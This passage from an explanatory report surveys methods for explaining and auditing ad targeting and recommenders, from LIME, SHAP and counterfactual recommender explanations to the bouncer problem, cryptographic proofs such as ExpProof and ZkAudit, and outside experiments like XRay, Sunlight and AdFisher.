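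Barocas and colleagues also point out that whoever selects the explanation gains power over the person who receives it. A lender could tell applicants how to qualify for the interest rate that earns the lender the most. A platform could likewise explain every ad by citing a rival advertiser's bid, which would be true but useless to the user. Giving people many counterfactuals would weaken this power, but anyone with enough of them could reconstruct the model, so companies have a reason to refuse.

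### A simpler model in place of the real one

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a surrogate method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain the output for one person x, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates the target system f. The weighting πₓ makes errors count more for cases that resemble x, since g only has to be right near x. Ω penalizes complexity, for example by limiting the number of features, to keep g simple enough to read.

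Applied to an ad prediction, LIME would go through four steps:

1. **Sampling.** It makes many altered copies of the user's history, each with some items removed at random.
2. **Querying.** It runs the target system on every copy and records the output.
3. **Weighting.** It gives each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the real history.
4. **Fitting.** It selects a few features and fits a weighted linear model to the recorded outputs. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

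LIME can find reasons that people would be unlikely to guess. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on new posts. LIME showed that for one post the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person asked to explain the classifier's choice would probably have given a plausible but wrong answer by pointing to a religious word.

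The coefficients in a LIME explanation are less reliable than they appear. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting such an explanation involves several sources of uncertainty. Wachter and colleagues found that local models of this kind can give widely different estimates of a variable's importance, even when there is only one variable.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose the system uses only a visit to a cycling website and the user's age, and predicts a 5% chance that this user responds to B, compared with 2% for the average person. It would predict 3% from the visit alone and 2% from the age alone.

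If the visit comes first, it adds 1 point and age then adds 2. If age comes first, it adds nothing and the visit then adds 3. SHAP averages the two orders, giving the visit 2 points and age 1. Together they account for the 3 points that separate this user from the average. For any number of features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

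Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up a credit for each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits must sum to the prediction, absent features must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen the features and decided what it means for one to be absent. A common shortcut fills in absent features as if all features were independent, which can produce people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has held a driving licence for 30 years.

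SHAP and counterfactuals can also explain the same prediction differently. B's ad would have been worth 0.10 euros without the visit and 0.15 without the age. If A's ad stayed at 0.20, B would have lost either way, so both features are equally good counterfactual explanations. SHAP, however, assigns the visit twice as much credit.

### Where ad targeting breaks the assumptions

Ribeiro and colleagues report using 5,000 samples for a single explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, note that LIME and similar methods assume an unlimited number of queries, which restricts their use to designers inspecting their own models. On a social platform, each query would need a copy of the user's account with a few items missing. Researchers can create some sock puppet accounts, but browsing with them changes the histories that the experiment is supposed to hold fixed.

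LIME is also designed for much more detailed output than an outside explainer gets. A browser shows which ad won, but not that it was worth 0.25 euros. If removing one "like" cut the predicted response to B from 5% to 4.1%, B would still win, so an outside explainer would see no change despite the large effect.

The explainer must also decide which features to vary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains image labels by hiding patches of the image, so it cannot show that a label depends on the colour of the whole picture. Explanations of ad targeting have a similar problem, because Meta's system also learns from the behaviour of other people, which does not appear in the user's own history. If the list of features omits the real cause, a surrogate will tend to attribute the result to a listed feature that usually accompanies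 that cause.

Both methods also need the system to stay the same between queries. Barocas and colleagues observe that lenders regularly retrain their models, so the rules may have changed by the time an applicant has followed the advice. Wachter and colleagues have suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep. A platform probably could not make a similar promise, because Meta adjusts an ad's value during a campaign to spread out the budget and, for housing ads, to correct imbalances in who has seen it. If an explainer changes one "like" and sees a different ad an hour later, the "like" may not have caused the difference.

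Rival bids are the most serious difficulty. In the usual counterfactual formula, f takes one person's data and returns a score. A loan model fits this fairly well, since an applicant's credit score does not normally depend on who else is applying. In an auction, the result also depends on the value of every other eligible ad. The 4% threshold for B exists only because A's ad was worth 0.20 euros. If A had run out of budget and nobody else had bid, B would have won with a predicted response of 1%, so the counterfactual explanation would be different even though the user and B's ad were the same.

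The user's history also affects the predictions for both ads. Suppose deleting a website visit cuts the predicted response to B to 3.5%, which makes B's ad worth 0.175 euros. B would then lose, unless the deletion also cuts the predicted response to A to 1.5%. In that case, A's ad would be worth only 0.15 euros and B would still win. An outside explainer could try to estimate how a visit affects B's chances over many auctions. That estimate would be useful, but it would not explain why B won this particular slot.

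### What the model believes and what is true

A counterfactual of this kind describes how a model would respond, which may have little to do with how the world works. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. It may be true that the trust would vanish if the person had a different star sign, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy. Similarly, the label "New mover" may have raised a user's predicted response to an ad, even if the user has lived at the same address for 20 years.

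Acting on an explanation also requires knowledge about the world. A counterfactual explanation assumes that all other variables stay constant, which is often impossible in practice. Barocas and colleagues describe a loan applicant who is told to earn more and therefore changes jobs. The new job resets the length of employment, which the model also uses, so the lender may refuse again. A user who withdraws a "like" from a cycling page faces a milder version of this problem, because the platform may have inferred the same interest from a shop's website.

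### Counterfactuals built for recommenders

Recommender systems that rank films or products have no rival bids, and researchers have developed counterfactual methods for them. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest set of a user's own actions whose removal would put a different item at the top. In the paper's example, a shop recommends a backpack because the user bought hiking shoes, reviewed a camera and rated a power bank. Without those three actions, the top recommendation would have been an iPad.

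PRINCE works on a recommender that represents users, items, reviews and categories as a network. The recommender scores items using a random walk that starts at the user, follows links and keeps jumping back to the start. It recommends the new item that the walk visits most often. PRINCE calculates how much each of the user's actions adds to that item's lead over a possible replacement. It then removes the largest contributors until the replacement ranks higher, repeats this for other replacements and keeps the smallest set of removed actions. Ghazimatin and colleagues proved that this method finds the smallest possible set without checking every combination.

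The size of the smallest set of actions depends on which items may replace the original recommendation. With Amazon data, the average explanation contained 5.09 actions when the replacement had to come from the top three recommendations, but 1.80 when it could come from the top twenty. Several sets may also share the minimum size. PRINCE considers only the user's own actions, partly to protect other people's privacy and partly because users cannot change anything else. This makes the explanations easier to act on, but they leave out whatever other people's behaviour contributed.

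Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, extended the idea to neural networks with a method called ACCENT. It estimates how the model would differ if it had been trained without a particular action, and how that would change the gap in score between the recommended item and a replacement. It adds actions to the explanation until their combined estimated effect exceeds the gap. Methods that considered only the recommended item's score, instead of the gap, needed explanations at least 1.5 times as long on average.

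ACCENT's estimates require the model's gradients and its Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradients change. Tran and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining the models without the named actions for 452 users of a film-rating dataset. Even with full access to the model, the explanations were correct, meaning the predicted replacement ranked first, in about 82% of cases for one recommender and only 57% for the other.

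*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods on three datasets and six recommenders. One test measured how often removing the actions named in an explanation pushed the recommended item out of the top three. The table gives the results for matrix factorisation, a classic recommender that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers. The average number of actions changed is in brackets. LXR, one of the methods, trains a separate network to produce the explanations.

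| Method | Amazon fashion | MovieLens films | Yahoo music |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 21% (0.4) | 14% (10.3) | 17% (4.0) |
| ACCENT | 26% (0.5) | 18% (1.0) | 27% (0.9) |
| LXR | 74% (1.8) | 81% (11.2) | 71% (2.5) |

These figures are consistent with the earlier ones because the tests were different. Tran and colleagues asked what a retrained model would recommend, while Nguyen and colleagues kept the model fixed and deleted actions from the user's history. It is also harder to push an item out of the top three than out of first place. PRINCE's proof covers only the random-walk recommender. A user who reads "because you watched these films" is unlikely to know which of these tests the explanation would pass.

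LXR succeeded on MovieLens, but its explanations named 11 films on average. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) had already cautioned that ACCENT's search may produce shorter explanations with more errors. The trade-off between length and accuracy is extreme for some recommenders that use the whole network of users and items. On MovieLens, one method pushed the recommended item out of the top three 98% of the time, but it changed about 222,000 of the dataset's 575,000 interactions per explanation. Some of these methods also took several minutes per explanation on the Yahoo data, while Meta's engineers have a second or two.

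Nguyen and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the recommender. LXR did well on matrix factorisation and one other model, but a version of LIME beat it by a wide margin on a third. An outside explainer that doesn't know what kind of model a platform runs would have trouble choosing between the two methods.

Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, call the faithfulness of explanations "critically underexplored" and say that most research has looked at whether explanations are clear, persuasive or satisfying. A language model used as a surrogate can produce explanations that have all three qualities and are still wrong. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, note that one model can give several plausible reasons for a person's choice, not all of which reflect the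 actual reason.

Barkan and colleagues measure faithfulness by deleting the items named in an explanation and dividing the model's new score for the recommendation by the old one. A low ratio means the named items mattered. Their own method, SPINRec, starts from another real user's history, moves gradually towards the history it has to explain, and adds up the gradients along the way. It does this from several starting points and keeps the explanation that scores best on a faithfulness measure. SPINRec outperformed every other method they tested, including LXR, but its selection step gives it an advantage on tests of this kind. The tests also used public datasets and fairly simple recommenders, not a live platform.

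Ghazimatin and colleagues argue that only a recommender's provider can produce true explanations, and that third parties can only offer rationalisations that look convincing. This holds for PRINCE, ACCENT and SPINRec, which need the provider's full data or the model's internals, but not for LIME, which needs only inputs and outputs. A third party could run LIME as well as the provider if it could submit altered histories and see the resulting scores, but ad platforms do not offer users such a service.

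## Why a single explanation cannot be checked

A person who receives a platform's explanation for an ad cannot tell from that explanation alone whether it is true. Le Merrer and Trédan proved this after the 2018 Facebook audit. They compare the platform to a bouncer who illegally turns a woman away from a club because of her skin colour, but tells her the problem is her white shoes. She is wearing white shoes and has been turned away, so nothing she can see contradicts him.

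### What one person can check

The proof covers any system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or show a particular ad. Le Merrer and Trédan divide the facts such a system has about people into *permitted features*, which the provider is willing to give as reasons, and *hidden features*, which it does not want to give, perhaps because the law forbids their use or because they would reveal a business secret. A rule is *permitted-only* if changing a person's hidden features never changes the decision.

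An explanation here is a general rule applied to one case: the club refuses anyone in white shoes, the woman is wearing white shoes, so the club refuses her. She can check that she is wearing white shoes and that the rule leads to the refusal she got. She can't check whether the club refuses everyone in white shoes, because she knows nothing about the other guests.

A false reason that passes both checks always exists:

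1. Take any decision about any person, whatever the real reason for it.
2. Consider the rule that gives this decision to everyone whose permitted features all match hers, and the opposite decision to everyone else.
3. This rule looks only at permitted features, so it mentions nothing that the provider wants to hide.
4. Applied to her, the rule gives the decision she received. An explanation based on it therefore fits both her and the decision, even if the real reason was a hidden feature.

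The rule in step 2 amounts to "because you are you", which would make most people suspicious. But many less peculiar rules also fit the decision the woman received, including the one about white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan show that exactly half of all permitted-only rules fit any one decision, because every rule has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and one of the two must match the decision in question.

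If the club has three permitted features, each a simple yes or no, there are eight kinds of guest and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that use only those features. Of these, 128 would fit her refusal. Seeing how the bouncer treats a guest of another kind would leave 64. After one guest of each kind, one rule would still fit every decision, even if the bouncer had gone by skin colour all along.

The proof shows that a true explanation and a false one can look the same to the person who receives them, not that any platform lies. It generously assumes that the provider always gives a full explanation that fits the case. Facebook's explanations in 2018 left out most of the attributes that advertisers had used, so users had even less to check.

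An outside explainer that has only one ad and one person's history has the same problem, since many details in that history could explain the ad.

### Pairs of people who should get the same decision

The woman could tell that the bouncer's reason was false if she saw him admit someone else in white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an *incoherent pair* if they are alike in every permitted feature but receive different decisions. A rule that uses only permitted features can't produce such a pair, because it treats both people the same way. A rule that uses hidden features always produces at least one, since otherwise those features would never affect a decision.

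Searching every possible pair would therefore always show whether the system uses a hidden feature, but most modern systems have too many combinations to make this possible. A partial search proves that the system uses a hidden feature if it finds one incoherent pair, but it cannot rule out a hidden feature if it finds none.

To estimate how long a search might take, Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each a good or bad risk. They trained 30 small neural networks on it and treated four features as hidden: employment, sex and personal status, age, and foreigner status. For each network, they set aside 50 customers and replaced each one's hidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, giving 2,450 altered profiles. Swapping all four features changed 4.25% of the decisions on average.

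Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that someone would have to test 160 pairs to be 99% confident of catching such a system, but 107 are enough. If each pair has a 4.25% chance of exposing the system, the chance that n pairs all fail to do so is (1 − 0.0425)ⁿ. This falls to 1% when n = ln(0.01)/ln(0.9575), or just over 106. Le Merrer and Trédan print no formula, but all five of their counts match this one at 99.9% confidence once the counts for employment and age are swapped. The table gives the corrected numbers.

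| Hidden features swapped | Decisions changed | Pairs for 99% | Pairs for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

These are averages, and the networks differed a lot. In a network one standard deviation below the average, swapping all four features changed only 1.12% of decisions, so reaching 99% confidence would take 409 pairs.

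Le Merrer and Trédan regard detection as impractical for an isolated user, which is fair, since few people would submit over 200 loan applications and a lender could block anyone who tried. An organisation could easily submit 107 pairs with a computer program. The greater difficulty with ads is that each one reaches few people.

Suppose that everyone in a disadvantaged group who gets a "yes" would also get one as a member of the favoured group. Le Merrer and Trédan's analysis then puts the chance that a matched pair is incoherent at

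b × (1 − α)

where b is the favoured group's chance of a "yes" and α is the other group's chance divided by b. If a lender approves 60% of men and 30% of women, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and 13 pairs give 99% confidence. If an ad reaches 1% of men and 0.5% of women, the disparity is just as large in proportion, but the chance is only 0.5% and the same confidence takes 919 pairs.

Matching the pairs is also harder on a social platform. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that platforms derive new features from what people do online, so outsiders may not know the full list. Two accounts that look identical may therefore differ in a permitted feature unknown to outsiders. Rival bids and advertisers' budgets can also cause two identical accounts to get different ads.

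Le Merrer and Trédan also remark that the test does not work on recommenders, because recommending one item does not exclude another. A bouncer must either admit or refuse a guest, so white shoes can't explain both outcomes. But "because you like cycling" can explain a bicycle ad for one person and a helmet ad for another without contradiction.

An auditor can't do much to restore the test by asking about one ad in one slot, which the ad either won or lost. The explanation "you like cycling" does not imply that every cyclist would have seen the ad in that slot, so a cyclist who saw something else is no evidence against it. Platforms' explanations are safe from this kind of refutation mainly because they imply so little.

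### Pooling explanations from many people

Users could still pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for inconsistencies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with a region, the set of people the rule is supposed to apply to. The explanation is accurate if the rule gives the same decisions as the real system for nearly everyone in the region.

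Testing this requires decisions about other people in the same region. If the region contains one person in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand people will include about one person from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the sample needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest region's share of the population. They also describe a method that works with about that much data, so large regions can be checked.

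Accurate explanations of complicated systems tend to cover tiny regions. In one example, the population lies on three spheres, one inside another, and people on the middle sphere get the opposite decision from everyone else. Any explanation that draws a straight boundary near a person on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 24 features, as in the German Credit data, that limit is one person in 94 billion.

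Real data need not look like nested spheres, and the general result also describes a worst case, since it shows only that every auditing method will be defeated by some system and set of explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations can be audited when the data is a table with few features. They are pessimistic about systems with very many features, and ad targeting is such a system.

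This result implies that a pool of users could easily test a generic explanation such as "people aged 18 to 24 in Germany", because millions of people fit it. The explanation would fail as an account of who sees the ad, because most of those people never saw it. An explanation that refers to a user's particular history might be more accurate, but hardly anyone else would have a history similar enough to test it.

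An explanation that passes Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's test could still mislead in some other way, so they treat the test as a minimum requirement. They conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can establish trust.

### Audits that the platform can see coming

Extra access helps only if the auditor gets the same answers as ordinary users. A December 2025 Reuters investigation, carried by Carrier Management (2025), described internal Meta documents about Japanese regulators searching the company's public Ad Library for scam ads. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most in the Ad Library. They then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found, according to a summary of the Reuters report in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues,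 2026).

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denied any intention to mislead. He said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters* reports. That is true of the ads that Meta deleted. But once Meta was removing the scam ads that regulators' searches would find, the results of those searches no longer indicated how many remained under other search terms.

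*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who can question a platform only through an interface built for audits. If the platform alters its answers there just enough to pass, the auditor cannot detect the change. The audit then establishes that the interface complies with the rules, but the platform itself may not. Surrogate explainers can be misled too, because they learn from the answers they receive and because, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, a model's decision has no single correct after-the-fact explanation.

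To do better, an auditor needs information that the platform does not control. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that auditors can detect manipulation if they know roughly what honest answers would look like and the platform does not know exactly what they expect. Auditors can also choose questions that leave little room for later changes. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) counts an audit as manipulation-proof if the platform can change the audited quantity only slightly by later swapping in a model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions.

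Godinot and colleagues suggest hiding from the provider which cases a regulator is checking. They consider a regulator who tests whether a system gives two groups positive decisions at similar rates. With 400 test cases split evenly between the groups, a provider could hide one percentage point of excess disparity by changing two answers. Under their protocol, the provider must first give answers for a much longer list of cases. The regulator then retrieves a random selection of those answers, using a cryptographic method that prevents the provider from learning which ones were selected.

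A provider that wants to cheat must now change answers throughout the list, so it is more likely to change one of the few that the regulator already knows from another source. Godinot and colleagues calculated how much this raises the chance of detection for providers that hide half of their unfairness. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, the chance rose from 68% to 90% when the regulator compared races and knew 50 answers independently. On a hate-speech dataset where one group was only 8% of the cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, which is still too low to be much use.

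The protocol needs a regulator who can compel the provider to take part, and a list of cases that resembles real use. Both are realistic for a lender. An ad platform would also have to say what competing ads were worth at the time, because otherwise its answers would not describe the auctions that users took part in.

### Proving that an explanation follows from a model

Cryptography can also stop a system from making up a new rule for each person, as the bouncer did. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME explanations, using the example of a bank and a loan applicant. Its system has two parts.

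One is a *commitment*, a short code that the bank computes from its model's weights and publishes. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later produce different weights that match it. The other is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the bank convince a customer that it carried out a computation correctly on secret data without revealing the data. A dishonest bank has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false result.

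The two parts work together as follows:

1. The bank commits to its model and to a secret random number.
2. The customer sends her details and a random number of her own.
3. The bank combines the two random numbers to generate the altered copies of her details that LIME needs. Neither side can steer the choice of copies.
4. The bank runs the committed model on her details and on the copies, then fits LIME's simple model to the results.
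5. She receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that the bank followed these steps, which her computer checks.

The shared randomness matters because LIME's explanation can change with the samples it uses. A bank that picked its own samples could keep trying new ones until it got an explanation it liked.

Proofs of this kind take far more computing than the original calculation, so Yadav and colleagues look for shortcuts. For example, the bank can supply a lower bound on the error that any simple model of this type could achieve, and prove that its own model's error is very close to that bound, rather than prove every step of the fitting. Checking the model this way takes less computing than fitting it again.

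The tests used three datasets with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than 700 weights in total, and the random forests had five or six decision trees. Each explanation used 300 altered copies. For neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes. The table gives averages for a version of LIME that weights all the copies equally. BorderLIME is a variant that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there.

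| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

Customers could easily check such proofs, but producing them takes more computation and is too slow for an explanation that must appear with the ad. A platform could generate proofs later for the few users who ask, so the delay might not matter. Model size would still be a problem, because a model with a few hundred weights is far smaller than the ones that choose ads.

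A valid proof would show that the explanation came from the committed model, but not that the same model was serving the ads. In the loan example, the proof covers the decision itself, so the bank can't easily use one model for decisions and another for explanations. But an ad reaches the user through an auction, which the proof doesn't cover.

The proof also doesn't show that the inputs are true. A loan applicant supplies her own details and knows whether they are right, but on an ad platform, the company holds the record of what the user did. It could run the computation correctly on a false or incomplete history.

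The proof guarantees that the bank ran LIME correctly, but LIME's explanation may still be unfaithful to the model. The explanations in these tests also listed only five features, so a hidden feature that ranked sixth would not appear. Yadav and colleagues add that someone could train a model to make biased decisions while its explanations look unbiased. Ruling that out would require a proof of how the provider trained the model.

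### Proofs about a recommender

Proofs of training exist for small models, including a recommender. In 2023 Twitter published the code of its recommendation algorithm but not the model's weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which allows audits of systems whose owners keep the weights secret. The provider commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, and the provider returns the result with a proof.

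They tried it on a small recommender based on a Facebook design, using about 900,000 film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users. In a *censorship audit*, someone who suspects that a platform is suppressing an item asks how highly the committed model ranks it. Estimating the item's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while narrowing the margin to 1 point took 25 times as many samples and cost $10.59.

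A *counterfactual audit* tests how the recommendations would change if the provider had trained the model on different inputs or with different settings. The audit required proving the whole training process twice, at a total cost of $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the average financial audit of a large American company, which costs about $13 million. The comparison understates what their method would cost at such a company, because its recommender would be vastly larger than theirs.

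ZkAudit covers the training that ExpProof leaves out, but it doesn't protect against a provider that tampers with the training data beforehand, and it reveals the model's architecture. It also doesn't prove that the platform uses the committed model to build anyone's feed. But a censorship audit does let users compare the committed model's rankings with what they see. If the model ranks a friend's posts near the top and they never appear, either the platform is running a different model or some later step is removing them.

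## Experiments on live platforms from outside

Researchers can run experiments on a platform without its cooperation, which cryptographic proofs require. They can set up accounts with different histories, record the ads or posts each one receives, and work out which differences in history changed the result. They did this first with Google's ads and later with TikTok's videos. On Facebook, they bought ads and varied the ads instead of the accounts.

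### Which email attracted which ad

Until November 2014, Gmail chose some of its ads by the content of a user's emails. Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues (2014) built *XRay* to find out which emails triggered which ads. The tool opens several *shadow accounts* for a user and copies a different random selection of the user's emails into each. If an ad keeps appearing in accounts that contain a certain email, and hardly ever in the others, that email probably triggered it.

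Copying the emails into accounts at random lets the researchers infer what causes an ad to appear, because any other property of the accounts should match an email's distribution only by luck. Suppose each account holds a random half of the emails and an ad has appeared in ten accounts. An email unconnected with the ad has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten, so out of 1,000 such emails, only about one would be a false lead. Lécuyer and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the number of accounts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of emails. In their Gmail experiments, they needed 8 accounts for 2 emails and 21 accounts for 51.

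Real ads are less tidy, because an account with the right email may miss the ad and an account without it may see the ad anyway. XRay therefore calculates how probable the observed pattern would be if the ad targeted a given email:

P = p₁ᵃ × (1 − p₁)ᵇ × p₀ᶜ × (1 − p₀)ᵈ

Here, a accounts with the email saw the ad and b did not, while c accounts without the email saw it and d did not. An account sees the ad with probability p₁ if it has the email and p₀ if it doesn't. If the ad targets none of the emails, every account has the same probability of seeing it. XRay starts with 0.7 for p₁, 0.01 for p₀ and 0.1 for the untargeted case, then adjusts all three to fit the data.

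In a hypothetical example, five of ten accounts contain an email about depression. Four of those five see an ad for shamanic healing, and none of the other accounts do. With the starting values, the probability of this pattern is about 0.07 if the ad targets the depression email and 0.00005 if it targets nothing. It is about 0.000001 if the ad targets an email about cars that is also in five accounts, two of which see the ad. XRay would identify the depression email as the target, as it did in the real experiment for an ad offering shamanic healing over the phone.

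The researchers also tested XRay on ads whose targeting they already knew. They bought four ads aimed at the keywords "Chaldean Poetry", "Steampunk", "Cosplay" and "Falconry", and XRay matched all four to the right emails. These were easy cases, since each topic appeared in only one email. In a test with 20 emails and other advertisers' ads, XRay found 109 of the 121 ads that members of the team had judged to be targeted.

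For Amazon and YouTube, Lécuyer and colleagues checked XRay against the platforms' own explanations, such as Amazon's statement that it recommended a colouring book because the user's wish list included crayons. XRay's results matched most of these explanations, but this shows the results were correct only if the explanations were. XRay also detected fewer targeted recommendations when several items attracted the same ones. On Amazon, the share it detected fell from 97% to about 30% when the wish lists contained similar products. Grouping those products raised the share to 93%, but XRay could then identify only the group responsible, not the product.

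### Separating targeting from coincidence

An experiment with hundreds of emails and thousands of ads will produce some matches by chance, and XRay could not estimate how likely any one match was to be a coincidence. A year later, the same Columbia University group built a system that could, described in *Sunlight* (Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015). The system divides the accounts into two sets. It uses a statistical model on the first set to find a small number of emails that predict each ad, then tests those predictions on the second set, which was not used in the search.

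The test asks how often chance alone would do as well. If each account has a probability α of containing a given email, the probability that it contains at least one of k emails is αₖ = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. When N test accounts see the ad and B of them contain at least one of the k emails, the p-value is

p = Σ (from i = B to N) [ N! / (i! (N − i)!) ] × αₖⁱ × (1 − αₖ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

In the Gmail experiment, α was 0.2. If ten test accounts see an ad and all ten contain the suspected email, the p-value is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If the hypothesis is that either of two emails triggers the ad, α₂ is 0.36 and the same evidence gives a p-value of about 1 in 27,000. Sunlight then raises the p-values to account for the number of hypotheses tested.

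This correction makes rare ads almost impossible to explain. An ad seen by only three test accounts cannot have a p-value below 0.2³ = 0.008, which is usually too high to remain significant after the correction in a large experiment. When Lecuyer and colleagues recorded ads on ordinary websites, the median ad appeared three times in the whole study.

On the same Amazon and YouTube data, every cause that Sunlight identified matched the platform's explanation, compared with 81% of XRay's on Amazon and 93% on YouTube. But Sunlight found only about half of the causes that the platforms reported, while XRay found 78% on Amazon and 68% on YouTube. Missing more causes to avoid wrong ones seems better for an outside system that explains targeting to users, because "no reliable explanation found" does less harm than a wrong answer.

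Lecuyer and colleagues ran Sunlight on Gmail for 33 days, until Google stopped the ads, using more than 300 emails spread across 119 accounts. Sunlight classed 2,890 of 19,543 different ads as targeted. Some of these targeted ads were linked to emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money trouble, although a Google help page said Gmail did not target ads on such sensitive information. The researchers could not tell whether an advertiser had chosen these topics or an algorithm had found the pattern by itself.

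Sunlight linked an ad for a luggage company to an email about ordering cheap drugs online, a connection that is hard to make sense of. The ad appeared 437 times over three days, almost always beside that email, so some targeting seems likely. If that email was the cause, a person or a language model looking for a sensible connection would have rejected it in favour of something about travel.

### Google's blank settings page

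*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) compared ads with Google's Ad Settings page, which showed the interests and demographics Google had inferred about a user. The paper's tool, AdFisher, starts ten fresh browsers at a time and randomly assigns half of them to a treatment, such as visiting a set of websites. All ten then collect ads from a news site. Most of the experiments ran 100 of these batches.

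AdFisher trains a classifier on 90% of the browsers to tell from the ads whether a browser received the treatment, so researchers don't have to guess which ads will differ. It then measures the classifier's accuracy on the remaining browsers. For the *permutation test*, it shuffles the treatment labels within each batch up to a million times. If the treatment had no effect, the real labels would be no easier to predict than shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the classifier does at least as well as it did with the real labels. Unlike Sunlight's test, this one doesn't require the browsers to be independent of one another, which is useful because they all draw on the same advertisers' budgets.

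In one experiment, 500 browsers visited websites about substance abuse and another 500 did nothing. The first group received ads for the Watershed rehabilitation centre more than 3,300 times, and the second group never received them. Yet the settings page listed no interests for any browser in either group. Three variations gave the same result.

The browsers had visited Watershed's own site, so the ads were probably *remarketing*, in which an advertiser pays to reach people who have been to its website. The ads therefore don't show that Google had inferred that the users had a drug problem. If they were remarketing, the blank page may have been accurate about inferred interests, but it still didn't explain why the ads appeared.

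In the best-known AdFisher experiment, Datta and colleagues set half of the browsers to male and half to female on the settings page, then had all of them visit job websites. The male group saw ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times, compared with 318 for the female group. This was the only one of five gender experiments with a significant difference. When the researchers repeated it two months later, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, all to the male group. The first result is strong evidence that the gender setting affected ads at that time, but not that Google usually showed women fewer ads for well-paid work.

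The settings did give users some control. Among browsers with an induced interest in dating, those that removed it from the settings page saw 34 ads with dating-related keywords, while those that kept it saw 109. Two similar tests of an interest in weight loss were inconclusive.

### One audience, different viewers

Researchers who buy ads can keep the audience settings the same and change the ad. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, did this on Facebook and used the platform's reports to advertisers to see who received each ad. With the same settings, bodybuilding ads could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and cosmetics ads one that was over 90% female.

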